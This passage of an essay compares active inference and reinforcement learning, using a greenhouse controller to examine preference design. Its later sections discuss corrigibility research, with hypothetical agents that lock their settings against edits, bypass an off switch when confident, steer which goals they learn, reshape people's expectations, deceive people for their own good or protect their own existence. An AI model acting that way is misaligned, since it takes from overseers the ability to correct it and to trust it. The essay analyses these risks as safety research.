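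Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that receives reward when a person presses a button on its head, and that learns to press the button itself by banging its head against a wall. If the button press were a preferred observation instead of a source of reward, the robot could still produce it the same way.

### Wishful inference

An agent can also deceive itself without tampering with its sensors, if its preferences influence what it infers to be true. We can call this wishful inference, and it is a particular risk in active inference, which represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes planning as working backwards from success. The agent assumes that it achieved its goals and infers which actions it most probably took.

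In the planning example, a cool reading from a thermometer that is right 90 per cent of the time lowered the probability of warm air from 0.5 to 0.1. If the controller uses C as its prior instead, with C(warm) at 0.95, the result is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

The controller now believes that the air is probably warm, although the only evidence says otherwise. With C(warm) at 0.99, the probability is 0.92.

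If the preference enters the model again at every time step, more evidence cannot correct a bad prior as it normally would. Each cool reading divides the odds of warm air by 9, and each use of C multiplies them by 19, so the odds roughly double at each step. If the air stays the same and the controller starts with even odds, then after five cool readings it assigns a 98 per cent probability to warm air. If it turns on the heater only when it infers that the air is cool, it will leave the heater off all night.

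The solution is to keep C separate from the model of the world, as Da Costa and colleagues do in their account of planning, and to use it only to score each plan's predicted results. C still makes some plans more probable than others, but it does not change how likely the air is to be warm under a given plan.

When C is kept separate from the model, the controller's belief after one cool reading stays at 0.1, however much it prefers warmth. It still has a reason to heat the thermometer, because the separation prevents its preferences from affecting how it interprets readings but does not stop it from changing them.

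## Where do the preferred observations come from?

Animals get their preferred observations mainly from evolution and development, while artificial agents get theirs from people. A designer can write the preferences down as numbers, or have the agent learn them from a signal, a stretch of experience or a set of demonstrations that the designer chooses. Minimising free energy gives an agent a way to pursue a preferred distribution, C, but does not determine what C should be. This is a problem for the claim, common among supporters of active inference, that the approach makes designing rewards unnecessary.

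### Preferences in living things

In the free energy account, an animal's preferred observations are those typical of the narrow range of conditions in which it can survive. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a blood temperature of 37 degrees, which a mammal maintains by shivering or sweating.

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) write in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that minimising free energy shapes an animal's brain through learning over its lifetime, and shapes the species over many generations. They also stress that the preferences belong to the animal, which would pursue them in any surroundings.

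The claim that things prefer their characteristic states is close to a tautology, since anything that stays in such states can be described as preferring them. That includes a stone, or a greenhouse full of dead seedlings that has settled at the outdoor temperature. The account is more informative about animals, because biologists can find out independently which conditions keep an animal alive. But a greenhouse controller runs as well at 9 degrees as at 22, so its target can't be derived from what keeps it running and has to come from a grower who wants tomatoes.

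### The dark room problem

The dark room problem is the objection that if living things minimised surprisal, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to them. A version of it applies to the greenhouse.

Suppose the controller has an accurate forecast of its readings but no C, and tries to keep their average surprisal low under that forecast. With the heater off, the thermometer always reads "cool", so the average surprisal is zero. With the heater on, it reads "warm" seven times in ten, and the average surprisal is 0.611 nats. The controller therefore leaves the heater off, and the seedlings freeze.

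Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argue that surprisal depends on what a creature expects, and that evolution has given most animals expectations that a dark room would violate. A creature that expects a varied world, regular meals and company will find the room surprising and leave. Only a creature that had evolved to live in dark rooms would be content there.

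In the greenhouse, this reply means giving the controller a preferred distribution, C. If C(warm) is 0.95, average surprisal under C is 3.00 nats with the heater off and 0.93 with it on, so the controller turns the heater on. If C(warm) is 0.05, average surprisal is 0.05 nats with the heater off and 2.11 with it on, so the controller leaves the heater off and stays in its cold, dark room. The controller minimises surprisal in both cases, so the difference in its behaviour comes only from C.

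Critics have focused on this point. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone object that the reply credits the animal with whatever expectations its behaviour requires. Whether an animal explores or hides, the explanation is that it expected to do so. Such an explanation can fit any behaviour, and it assumes the goals it was supposed to explain.

In *The Dark Room Problem in Predictive Processing and Active Inference, a Legacy of Cognitivism?* (2019), Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley instead trace the paradox to the belief that an agent's model of the world should be accurate. A controller with an accurate model predicts that a greenhouse will be cold on a winter night, and does nothing to warm it. It acts only if its model is biased towards warmth. This explains why an agent needs a biased model, but not which way the bias should go.

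Defenders have two answers. One is that the goals come from evolution, not from the theorist. This is reasonable for animals, and it makes the theory testable whenever biologists can work out what a species needs without first observing its behaviour. But then evolution explains the goals, and the free-energy theory explains only how the animal pursues them.

The other answer is curiosity. Anil Seth and colleagues, replying to Sun and Firestone in 2020, pointed out that an agent planning with expected free energy also values information, so it has a reason to leave a dark room and look around. But curiosity wouldn't make an animal eat, and it may not keep an agent exploring. In the FrozenLake experiment, an active inference agent without preferences explored the ice at first. Sajid and colleagues note that in an unchanging world such an agent soon has little left to learn, and its behaviour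 loses its purpose.

### Does reward have a better origin?

The reward framework has a similar gap. Sajid and colleagues, like Friston and colleagues before them, call its account of behaviour circular. People go to the café because coffee is rewarding, and we call coffee rewarding because people go to the café for it. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to preferences. Saying that people go to the café because they expect to be drinking coffee at nine explains no more, unless we have evidence of that expectation other than their going there.

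Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield address this question for reward in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). A berry has a colour, a taste and a sugar content, but no built-in reward, so the animal's brain has to work out what the berry is worth. Its value also changes, since a fifth helping is worth less than the first. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals keep track of several internal quantities, compare each with a desired level, and try to reduce the differences. A berry is then valuable to the extent that the animal is short of what it contains.

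Homeostatic reinforcement learning also assumes desired levels, and so in effect does a preferred distribution of observations, C, that peaks at a healthy blood temperature. Neither framework explains where these levels come from. In animals they can be attributed to evolution, but that explanation isn't available for machines.

### Preferences that the designer writes down

The simplest way to specify an artificial agent's preferred observations is to assign a number to each possible observation, such as the +4 and −4 nats in the FrozenLake experiment. Sajid and colleagues describe these numbers as a replacement for writing a reward function. Only the difference between the numbers matters, because a softmax turns them into probabilities. A gap of 8 nats makes the frisbee nearly 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as the hole, and 104 and 96 would give the same ratio.

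Besides choosing the right variables, the designer has to decide how strong each preference should be and whether it should change over time. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* is one of the few studies to test these decisions. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri placed active inference agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and no obstacles. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn what each move did. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves, so an agent could choose among 256 sequences. Only the six sequences that combine two moves down with two moves right reach the goal.

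Each preference was either hard or soft, and either fixed or time-indexed. A hard preference put almost all the probability on one square, while a soft one spread it over several squares, with more on those closer to the target. A fixed preference was the same at every step, while a time-indexed one had a different target square at each step, and these squares formed a route. Ten agents of each of the four kinds went through 200 episodes.

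| Preference | How many of the ten agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, time-indexed | all of them in every episode from episode 8 |
| Soft, time-indexed | all of them in most episodes after a slower start, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, fixed | at least 60 per cent in most episodes, after a sharp drop near episode 50 |
| Hard, fixed | at least 60 per cent in most episodes, after a smaller drop near episode 50 |

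With fixed preferences, agents with soft goals reached the goal 15 per cent of the time and agents with hard goals 14.2 per cent. These figures are much lower than those in the table because they appear to be percentages of time steps, not episodes. An agent can be at the goal only on the last of its five steps, so its maximum score is 20 per cent. If the figures do refer to time steps, the two kinds of agent succeeded in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, this small difference is weak evidence that soft preferences are better.

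The time-indexed agents were more reliable but learned less about the effects of their moves. They settled on one route and kept to it, while the agents with fixed preferences found all six. The researchers suggest that the agents with fixed preferences might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this.

### Why an untried plan can look safe

At some points in training, the risk part of G led the agents with fixed preferences to give better scores to certain plans that missed the goal than to plans that reached it.

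An agent that has rarely tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so it spreads its prediction over many squares. KL divergence penalises a spread-out prediction less than a confident prediction of the wrong square. Suppose a hard, fixed preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. Predicting a wrong square with certainty gives a risk of 4.61 nats, while spreading the prediction evenly over all nine squares gives 1.91.

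A familiar plan that reaches the goal spends three steps on other squares first, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.90. A plan the agent knows nothing about has a total risk of 4 × 1.91, or 7.62, so it looks much better than the plan that works. With time-indexed preferences, every square on the route is the preferred one when the agent gets there, and the total risk of the plan that works falls to 0.33. This is why the agents with hard, time-indexed goals did not have the problem.

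Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents scored each plan partly by its variational free energy, which was high for plans with uncertain results. They also chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that began with it. All six successful plans consist of moves down and right, so those moves usually had the highest totals even when a bad plan ranked first. Occasionally the wrong move had the highest total, which led to the drops in performance.

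The researchers also find a benefit in this behaviour, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan learns where it leads. In some of their agents, the misleading plans became less probable from about episode 160 onwards. Trying a bad plan does little harm on a three-by-three grid, but a greenhouse controller that scores plans the same way might open the vent all night in January because it has never done so, and one such night would kill the seedlings.

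### The environment's reward as an observation

The second method treats high values of the environment's reward signal as the preferred observations, so researchers can run active inference agents on standard reinforcement learning tests. This method keeps all the mistakes in the original reward function, even if the agent never fakes the signal.

It also adds a decision about how much reward the agent should prefer. Suppose the greenhouse sends one point of reward per degree. An agent that prefers about 22 points then behaves like the 22-degree controller, while one that prefers as many points as possible behaves like the warmth maximiser.

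Tschantz and colleagues took the second course in their 2019 paper. The designers of these tests want agents to collect as much reward as possible, so the researchers made the agent's score rise with every increase in predicted reward, as the warmth maximiser's does. In effect, their C kept rising with the reward.

Their agent learned to balance a pendulum and to control a simulated hopping robot in under 100 rounds of training, far fewer than a standard model-free method needed. But for these two tasks, the researchers switched off the part of G that rewards information, since the environments already gave plenty of guidance. The agent then used a learned model to find the plan with the most predicted reward. The result is good evidence for planning with a model but not much evidence about preferred distributions.

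Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, kept more of the theory. Their agent had a distribution over the rewards it preferred. It minimised the divergence between that distribution and the rewards it predicted, and also sought information about how the environment worked. The researchers argue that this makes it easier to express goals in which more is not always better, but none of their four tests needed such goals. Three gave reward for success or good movement, and the fourth gave no reward and measured how much of a maze the agent explored.

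### Preferences counted up from experience

An agent can also learn C by counting what it observes. It starts with a small count for each possible observation, adds one whenever that observation occurs, and uses each observation's share of the total as its preferred probability. These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over distributions, so the agent can update its preferences by ordinary Bayesian learning.

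Sajid and colleagues tried this on FrozenLake. They removed all preferences and gave every type of score a starting count of 1. An agent that happened to fall into the hole early kept observing itself there and came to prefer it. If ten episodes in a row ended that way, the counts for that time step would be 11 for the hole, 1 for the frisbee and 1 for a neutral score. The hole would then have a preferred probability of 0.85 and be worth 2.4 nats more than the frisbee. Other agents happened to find the frisbee first and came to prefer it.

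In a further test, the agent had to learn both its preferences and the effects of its situation. Curiosity made every square attractive at first, so it explored, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues consider this a success because the agent settled into a consistent way of behaving and kept to it. They add that hiding in holes would clearly be undesirable if the aim were to solve a task set in advance.

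A controller that learns its preferences from its readings can fail at a task the grower set in advance. Suppose a greenhouse controller starts with one count each for warm and cool readings, and a vent is stuck open during the first 100 readings, 90 of which are cool. The controller now has 11 warm counts and 91 cool ones, so C(warm) is 0.11. After someone repairs the vent, keeping the air warm scores 2.23 nats per step and keeping it cool scores 0.11. The controller prefers the lower score, so it keeps the greenhouse cool. Eighty more warm readings would make the counts equal, but the controller will not produce them while it prefers cool air.

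Even without a fault, chance has a large influence. Suppose the greenhouse responds perfectly to the heater and the controller always picks the plan with the lowest score. After the first reading, one count is 2 and the other is 1, and the controller keeps producing whichever reading came first. If it instead chooses at random, with the probabilities in its current C, it behaves like Pólya's urn, a model in probability theory. The share of warm readings eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 per cent. Identical controllers in identical greenhouses would therefore end up with different preferences, all unrelated to what the plants need.

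Sajid and another team developed the method further in *Exploration and Preference Satisfaction Trade-off in Reward-Free Learning* (2021). They tested agents that learned preferences over states or outcomes in FrozenLake and in a small three-dimensional world. In a stable environment, the agents became confident in their preferences and acted on them. When the environment kept changing, the agents stayed uncertain about their preferences and kept exploring. That is a sensible response to change, and it would delay the controller in learning to prefer the cold. But the method still can't distinguish what the agent often experiences from what is good for anyone.

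### Preferences learned from experts

Learning from demonstrations avoids part of this problem, because the experience comes from someone competent. In their 2019 paper, Tschantz and colleagues mention earlier work by Ozan Çatal and colleagues, who learned the preferred distribution over rewards from examples. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2022), Jin Young Shin, Cheolhyeong Kim and Hyung Ju Hwang proposed a simple way to learn preferences from an expert's behaviour. They treat expected free energy as a negative value function, which lets them approach the task as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

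The greenhouse controller could learn C from a season of the grower's readings. Like the base distribution of a quantiliser, this record captures things the grower never thought to write down, but it also captures the grower's limitations. If the old heater could not get above 18 degrees in January, the record will centre on 18, and the controller will keep the air at that temperature even after the grower buys a better heater.

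Rare but essential actions cause more trouble, because how often an expert does something in demonstrations is a poor guide to how much it matters. Suppose the grower opens the vent for ten minutes each dawn to let out the damp air. At one reading every ten minutes, the vent is open in one reading out of 144. A C learned from these shares gives "vent open" a surprisal of 4.97 nats and "vent closed" one of 0.01. A controller that reproduces the shares with the right timing will still air the greenhouse. A controller that seeks the most probable observation, as many active inference planners do in a predictable world, will never open the vent, and mould will kill the plants.

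Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out a related difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is as good as any other. The designer therefore has to make assumptions about what kind of goal the expert is likely to have. Setting C equal to the observed frequencies makes one such assumption, and the vent example shows that it can be wrong.

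### Does active inference make reward engineering unnecessary?

Researchers often say that active inference does without rewards. Akgül and colleagues report that it is studied as a way to unify perception, action and learning "without explicit rewards or value functions". Sajid and colleagues say that it avoids the problem of designing a reward function by replacing that function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes.

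Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, makes the most ambitious version of the claim. The paper responds to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. Wen objects that somebody would still have to write a reward function for each of the user's goals, so preparing rewards would simply replace preparing data. Wen argues that an active inference agent could avoid this because its objectives come from its own model and preferences. The agent would get its knowledge of the world from a large language model and choose actions by minimising expected free energy.

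Wen's example is a laboratory assistant that is testing an enzyme when an indicator unexpectedly turns yellow, a sign of acid. The assistant compares four plans. Measuring the acidity and then slowly adding a base scores 0.2, asking a person for help scores 0.4, adding the base at once scores 0.6, and starting again scores 0.8. It chooses the first plan, which has the lowest score, and corrects the acidity safely. Wen contrasts this assistant with a reinforcement learning assistant that is told only to finish efficiently and might splash corrosive liquid by rushing.

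The paper is conceptual, and nobody built either assistant. The comparison also has the same fault as the one between the warmth maximiser and the 22-degree controller, since the two assistants have different objectives. Wen gives the active inference assistant five preferences at the start, each with a weight:

- no corrosive liquid on the bench or the researcher (0.95)
- enzyme activity above 90 per cent (0.90)
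- the test finished within 30 minutes (0.85)
- little wasted material (0.80)
- a detailed log (0.75)

A reinforcement learning assistant with a penalty for spills would have a reason to be careful too. Wen replies that engineers can't foresee every hazard that needs a penalty. But somebody also had to foresee spills to put them at the top of this list.

The weights need as much care as any reward function. Suppose each weight is the preferred probability of a separate yes-or-no outcome. One plan is certain to spill some liquid but finishes on time without waste, and another spills nothing but is late and wasteful. If the plans are otherwise equal, the first scores 3.00 + 0.16 + 0.22 = 3.38 nats and the second scores 0.05 + 1.90 + 1.61 = 3.56 nats. The assistant chooses the plan with the lower score, so it spills the liquid. If the weight on avoiding spills were 0.96 instead of 0.95, it would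 choose the other plan. An engineer who finds and corrects this is engineering a reward, even if the weight is called a preferred probability.

Wen also criticises reinforcement learning for relying on special sensors to provide feedback. The active inference assistant has a spill detector, which responds to liquid on the bench. The assistant's preference also covers the researcher, whom the detector does not monitor.

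The proposal to state preferences in ordinary language is more promising. A grower could write "keep the tomatoes healthy" and use the language model to rate how well each predicted outcome fits. This could save a lot of work if the ratings were good, but a reward maximiser could save the same work by using the same model to score outcomes.

The case that active inference saves designers work is stronger for exploration. The information terms in its objective can replace some of the curiosity bonuses and intermediate rewards that designers add to reinforcement learning agents. Tschantz and colleagues (2020) tested this on the mountain car task, with a reward only at the top of the hill. Their agent reached the top in the first episode, while the same agent without the information term failed on average to explore well enough over 25 episodes. On a second task, catching a ball in a cup, the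 information term made little difference, probably because random movements were enough to find the reward. They averaged each result over five runs.

The grid experiment in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* suggests the opposite. Only the agents whose designers had specified a target square for every step succeeded every time after the first few episodes. Specifying those targets takes more engineering than most reward functions require. Agents given only the final goal had to rely more on exploration, and they failed in roughly a quarter of their episodes on a grid of nine squares.

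Whether active inference does without rewards depends on what people want from the agent. If any stable behaviour is acceptable, nobody has to specify preferences, because the agent can learn them by counting its observations. But if a greenhouse controller holds the temperature at 9 degrees because that is what it has observed most often, the grower will want to change its preferences and will have to decide what the new ones should be.

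## Who has the authority to choose and revise them?

Neither active inference nor reinforcement learning determines who may set an agent's goals. Several parties can influence the preferred distribution C of a greenhouse controller:

- The designer, a company that sells controllers, picks the default target and decides which settings customers can change.
- The operator, here the grower who owns the greenhouse, picks a temperature for the crop.
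- The user, a worker who picks the fruit, can adjust the controller's panel during a shift.
- Other people feel the effects without touching the panel. The energy supplier, for instance, has to meet the heater's demand for power.
- The controller itself changes C if it learns its preferences from experience.

Suppose the grower switches to cucumbers and wants 26 degrees, the worker wants 18 because picking in the heat is exhausting, and the supplier wants the heater to use less power in the evening. Somebody has to combine these wishes into one C.

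### Averaging and multiplying targets

Suppose the grower's target is a bell curve centred on 26 degrees and the worker's is one centred on 18, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. One way to combine the targets is to average the two probabilities for each temperature. Another is to multiply them and rescale the results to add up to one.

The average has two peaks, at 18 and 26 degrees, and makes 22 degrees about 1,500 times less likely than either. The product has a single peak at 22, which neither party chose. The table shows the KL divergence of three plans from each combined target, assuming the controller can hold a temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

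| Plan | Divergence from the average | Divergence from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 18, or hold 26 | 0.69 | 16.15 |
| Hold 22 | 5.42 | 0.15 |
| Toss a coin between 18 and 26 | 0 | 15.46 |

When C is an average of two people's wishes, the compromise is the worst plan and the coin toss is the best. A controller that can't randomise will side with one party. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, describe the risk part of G as "mode-seeking" and count this as a form of caution, because the agent avoids outcomes that are improbable under C. With an averaged C, those outcomes include the compromise.

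The two methods also respond differently to changes in the weights. If the grower's target gets 51 per cent of the weight in the average, a controller that seeks the most probable temperature always chooses 26. In a weighted product, the same weights move the peak only from 22 to 22.08.

Multiplying targets is equivalent to adding rewards, if each person's reward is the logarithm of their C. Multiplying gives more influence to people who state their preferences firmly. If the worker claims a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the peak of the product falls to 19.6 degrees, so everybody has a reason to exaggerate how firm their preferences are. It also gives each person a veto, because a temperature has zero probability in the product if anyone assigns it zero probability. That is useful if the worker rules out 40 degrees for health reasons. But if every temperature is ruled out by somebody,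 the product is zero everywhere and can't be used as a target.

The supplier's preference is about power, and it conflicts with the others only because heating the greenhouse uses power. Suppose it is 2 degrees outside, each degree of warming takes 1 kilowatt, and the supplier wants evening use to be near 12 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying this preference into the product target moves the best temperature from 22 to 21.1 degrees.

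Whoever chooses between averaging and multiplying therefore has a good deal of power over the result. That person is likely to be the designer, who may never have met the grower or the worker.

### Can people read the target and object to it?

Supporters of active inference often claim that its agents' goals are easier to inspect. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, contrast today's "black boxes" with explicit generative models that divide the world into discrete states. They argue that people can query such a model directly and examine its inferences afterwards. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) adds that an active inference agent's beliefs and preferences are separate parts of its model. If the agent behaves strangely, an investigator can look for the cause in its beliefs, its preferences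 or its model's assumptions.

This is an advantage in a small system. If the vent is open on a January night, the grower can check whether the controller believed that the air was hot or preferred it to be cold. A model-free reinforcement learner stores only what it has learned to do, so the grower could not tell which explanation was right. However, the grower can make the same check on a model-based agent with a written reward function. A reward rule such as "one point per degree" is at least as easy to read as a table of probabilities, and a worker can object to either.

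The advantage shrinks in larger systems. If the preferred observation is the environment's reward signal, C shows only that the agent prefers high reward, and people have to read the reward function to learn what earns it.

Other designs define C over the internal states that a neural network has learned. Such a C might specify that the seventh of thirty numbers should be near 0.4, which the grower can't interpret. A preferred camera image is easier to inspect, but the grower can't tell from it whether the agent prefers the green leaves, the closed door or the afternoon light.

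Da Costa, Gavenčiak and their co-authors suggest building complicated models out of simple linear pieces, because neural networks would probably make the result harder to interpret. They also expect the models they describe to be insufficient for many purposes. Readability therefore depends mainly on whether people can name the model's states, and much less on whether the goal is a distribution or a reward.

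Being able to read the target does not give the worker any say over it. Friston, Ramstead and their co-authors acknowledge that their approach raises "the question of authority and power", and that designers need to guard against abuses of power. They doubt that technical means alone can stop AI systems from reinforcing existing hierarchies, and expect society to need new policies, regulations and ethical norms as well.

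### Would the agent accept a change?

Suppose the controller's C is a bell curve centred on 22 degrees, and the grower wants to move the centre to 18 for lettuces. Under the present C, a step at 18 degrees has a penalty 8 nats above the minimum, which adds up to 80,000 nats over 10,000 steps. If the controller can foresee the edit and lock the settings, it has a strong reason to lock them. Because it plans by its present C, it has no reason to rewrite its own preferences, but it also has a reason not to let anyone else rewrite them. A simple controller whose model contains no edits or locks does not have this problem.

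Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists five criteria that go back to Nate Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, should not prevent the press, should not cause it, should make any new agents it creates corrigible, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of problems in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its rewards. It instead proposes several objectives in order of priority. The theorem is about agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, so it applies to active inference agents only when they amount to reward maximisers.

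### The off-switch game

An agent may accept correction if it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the controller plans to keep the greenhouse at 26 degrees all night. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to the plan being worth 10 points to the grower and a 30 per cent probability to it being worth −20. The grower knows which is true. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point on average. Switching off is worth zero. Waiting for the grower to decide is worth 7 points on average, because the grower will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

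Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is perfectly rational, waiting for that person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The result changes if the person makes mistakes.

| Controller's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait, if the grower never errs | Wait, if the grower errs one time in ten |
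|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the grower errs one time in ten, the controller does better by bypassing the switch once its confidence exceeds about 95 per cent. This can be the right decision, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. But it is dangerous if the controller's confidence is misplaced.

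They also give a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the plan's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′(U) measures how quickly that chance rises with the plan's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track the plan's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random.

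*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A wide C differs in effect from uncertainty about C. If the controller gives equal probability to every temperature from 18 to 26 degrees, it tolerates any temperature in that range but is still certain about its preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent can replace several possible reward functions with their average unless it can learn which is correct. To gain anything from waiting, an active inference controller would need a hidden state for "what the grower wants" and a model in which pressing the switch is evidence about that state. G would then also give it a reason to ask, since the answer is informative.

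### Where the off-switch result fails

A designer who makes an agent as uncertain as possible for safety will make it easier to correct but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that programs a robot for an unknown customer. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence about what customers want, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their model covers only one decision, and the robot's off switch is its only source of information. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

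The game also includes only one person. Suppose the controller serves the grower, and the worker presses the switch because of the heat. If the worker's comfort is unrelated to what the grower wants, the controller learns nothing about the grower's utility from the press and has no reason to allow it. Uncertainty about preferences makes an agent defer to the people whose preferences it is trying to satisfy, so somebody must first decide who those people are.

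The agent also needs to consider the right possible rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the designer allowed only for targets between 20 and 28 degrees, the controller could never learn that the grower wants 16, and would have to treat repeated presses of the switch as mistakes. Carey recommends systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

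*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that private information can also make the result fail, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

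| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to allow the code only on the new system, which scores 1 point on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75 points, if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking, since that code is fairly harmless on either system, and asks only about the other kind. A greenhouse controller with a humidity sensor that the grower can't read could have the same reason not to ask.

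Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, it is optimal for the assistant to always defer. But giving the person only some of the missing information, or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty about goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer trajectories, and so has no reason to delay shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates.

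*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that an agent that cares about people's preferences will care whether it is evading an order, because the order expresses a preference. This is plausible for such an agent, but a controller with preferences only about temperature has no preferences about orders.

### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns what people want can be easier to correct, but anyone who decides what evidence it receives can also change its goals. Suppose the controller gives a probability of 0.9 to "the grower wants warmth" and 0.1 to "the grower wants cool air". It expects 20 per cent of requests on the panel to be for less heat in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. Each request for less heat multiplies the odds of "cool air" by four, so three in a row raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.88. If the worker makes the requests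 and the controller attributes them to the grower, the worker has changed C without authority. An energy supplier that ran the panel's software could do the same remotely.

The controller can also influence which preferences it learns. Suppose holding 22 degrees in winter has an average penalty of 0.5 nats per step, while a controller that preferred 10 degrees could leave the heater off and have no penalty. If the controller scores each future step by the C it expects to have at that step, learning to prefer 10 degrees lowers its total penalty by 5,000 nats over 10,000 steps. This would give it a reason to seek evidence for the easier target, for instance by asking about the preferred temperature only just after a heating bill arrives.

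Scoring the future by the present C removes this incentive but makes the controller resist edits again. A better solution is for the controller to treat the grower's wishes as a fact it does not control, and to score plans by its present beliefs about them. Faking evidence of those wishes then gains it nothing, because its beliefs take the faking into account.

This solution assumes that the controller can't change the grower's wishes, but often it can. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with a system. Measuring success by how well a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that has changed what they want. The paper also asks which preferences should count when people have several layers of them. A grower who turns down the heat after seeing the bill may still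 want a good harvest in June, and the controller needs to know which wish takes priority.

### Agents that learn other people's preferences

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and their co-authors propose active inference agents that infer people's models of the world, including their preferences, and act to satisfy those preferences. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of their experience under their own model, and harm as the negative of that number. A greenhouse at 22 degrees therefore harms both the grower and the worker, because neither expected that temperature. The agent's preferred distribution over harm gives more probability to low harm than to high harm. Because G penalises ambiguity, the agent has a reason to ask people questions when it is unsure how they are doing.

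One option described for several people is to give each person the same preferred distribution and multiply the distributions together. The result depends on the distribution's shape. At 22 degrees, the grower and the worker each suffer 8 nats of harm above their minimum. At 18 or 26 degrees, one suffers 32 nats and the other none. If the preferred probability falls exponentially with harm, the controller minimises their total harm and chooses 22 degrees.

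Suppose the distribution instead gives each person a 0.9 probability of harm below 5 nats and 0.1 of anything worse. The penalty is then 4.61 nats at 22 degrees, where both people's harm is above the threshold, and 2.41 at 18 or 26, where only one person's is. The controller therefore satisfies one person completely and leaves the other above the threshold. Da Costa et al. call the choice of joint distribution "a complex ethical and societal question" and leave it open.

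Their definition of harm also gives an agent a reason to steer people's expectations. If the worker comes to expect 24 degrees instead of 18, the harm at 26 degrees falls from 32 nats to 2. An agent could cause this shift by raising the temperature slowly over a few weeks, and would count it as an improvement in the worker's well-being.

The authors warn that an agent of this kind might disobey explicit orders when it judges that people would be better off, so they suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough. They also warn that it might deceive people for their own good, and that it might learn to protect its own existence because it must exist to help, although they expect it to give people's well-being priority. All this is conceptual, since nobody has yet built agents that can represent other agents with differently structured models.

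Friston, Ramstead and their co-authors propose a larger network in which people and machines share parts of their generative models. Preferences belong to those models, so sharing them can lead to shared goals. That would remove the conflict between the grower and the worker, but only if at least one of them changed their preference. They insist that the network should protect individuality, and they warn against losing a healthy diversity of perspectives. They do not say how the network should choose between 18 and 26 degrees if the grower and the worker still disagree.

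### A gatekeeper with its own preferences

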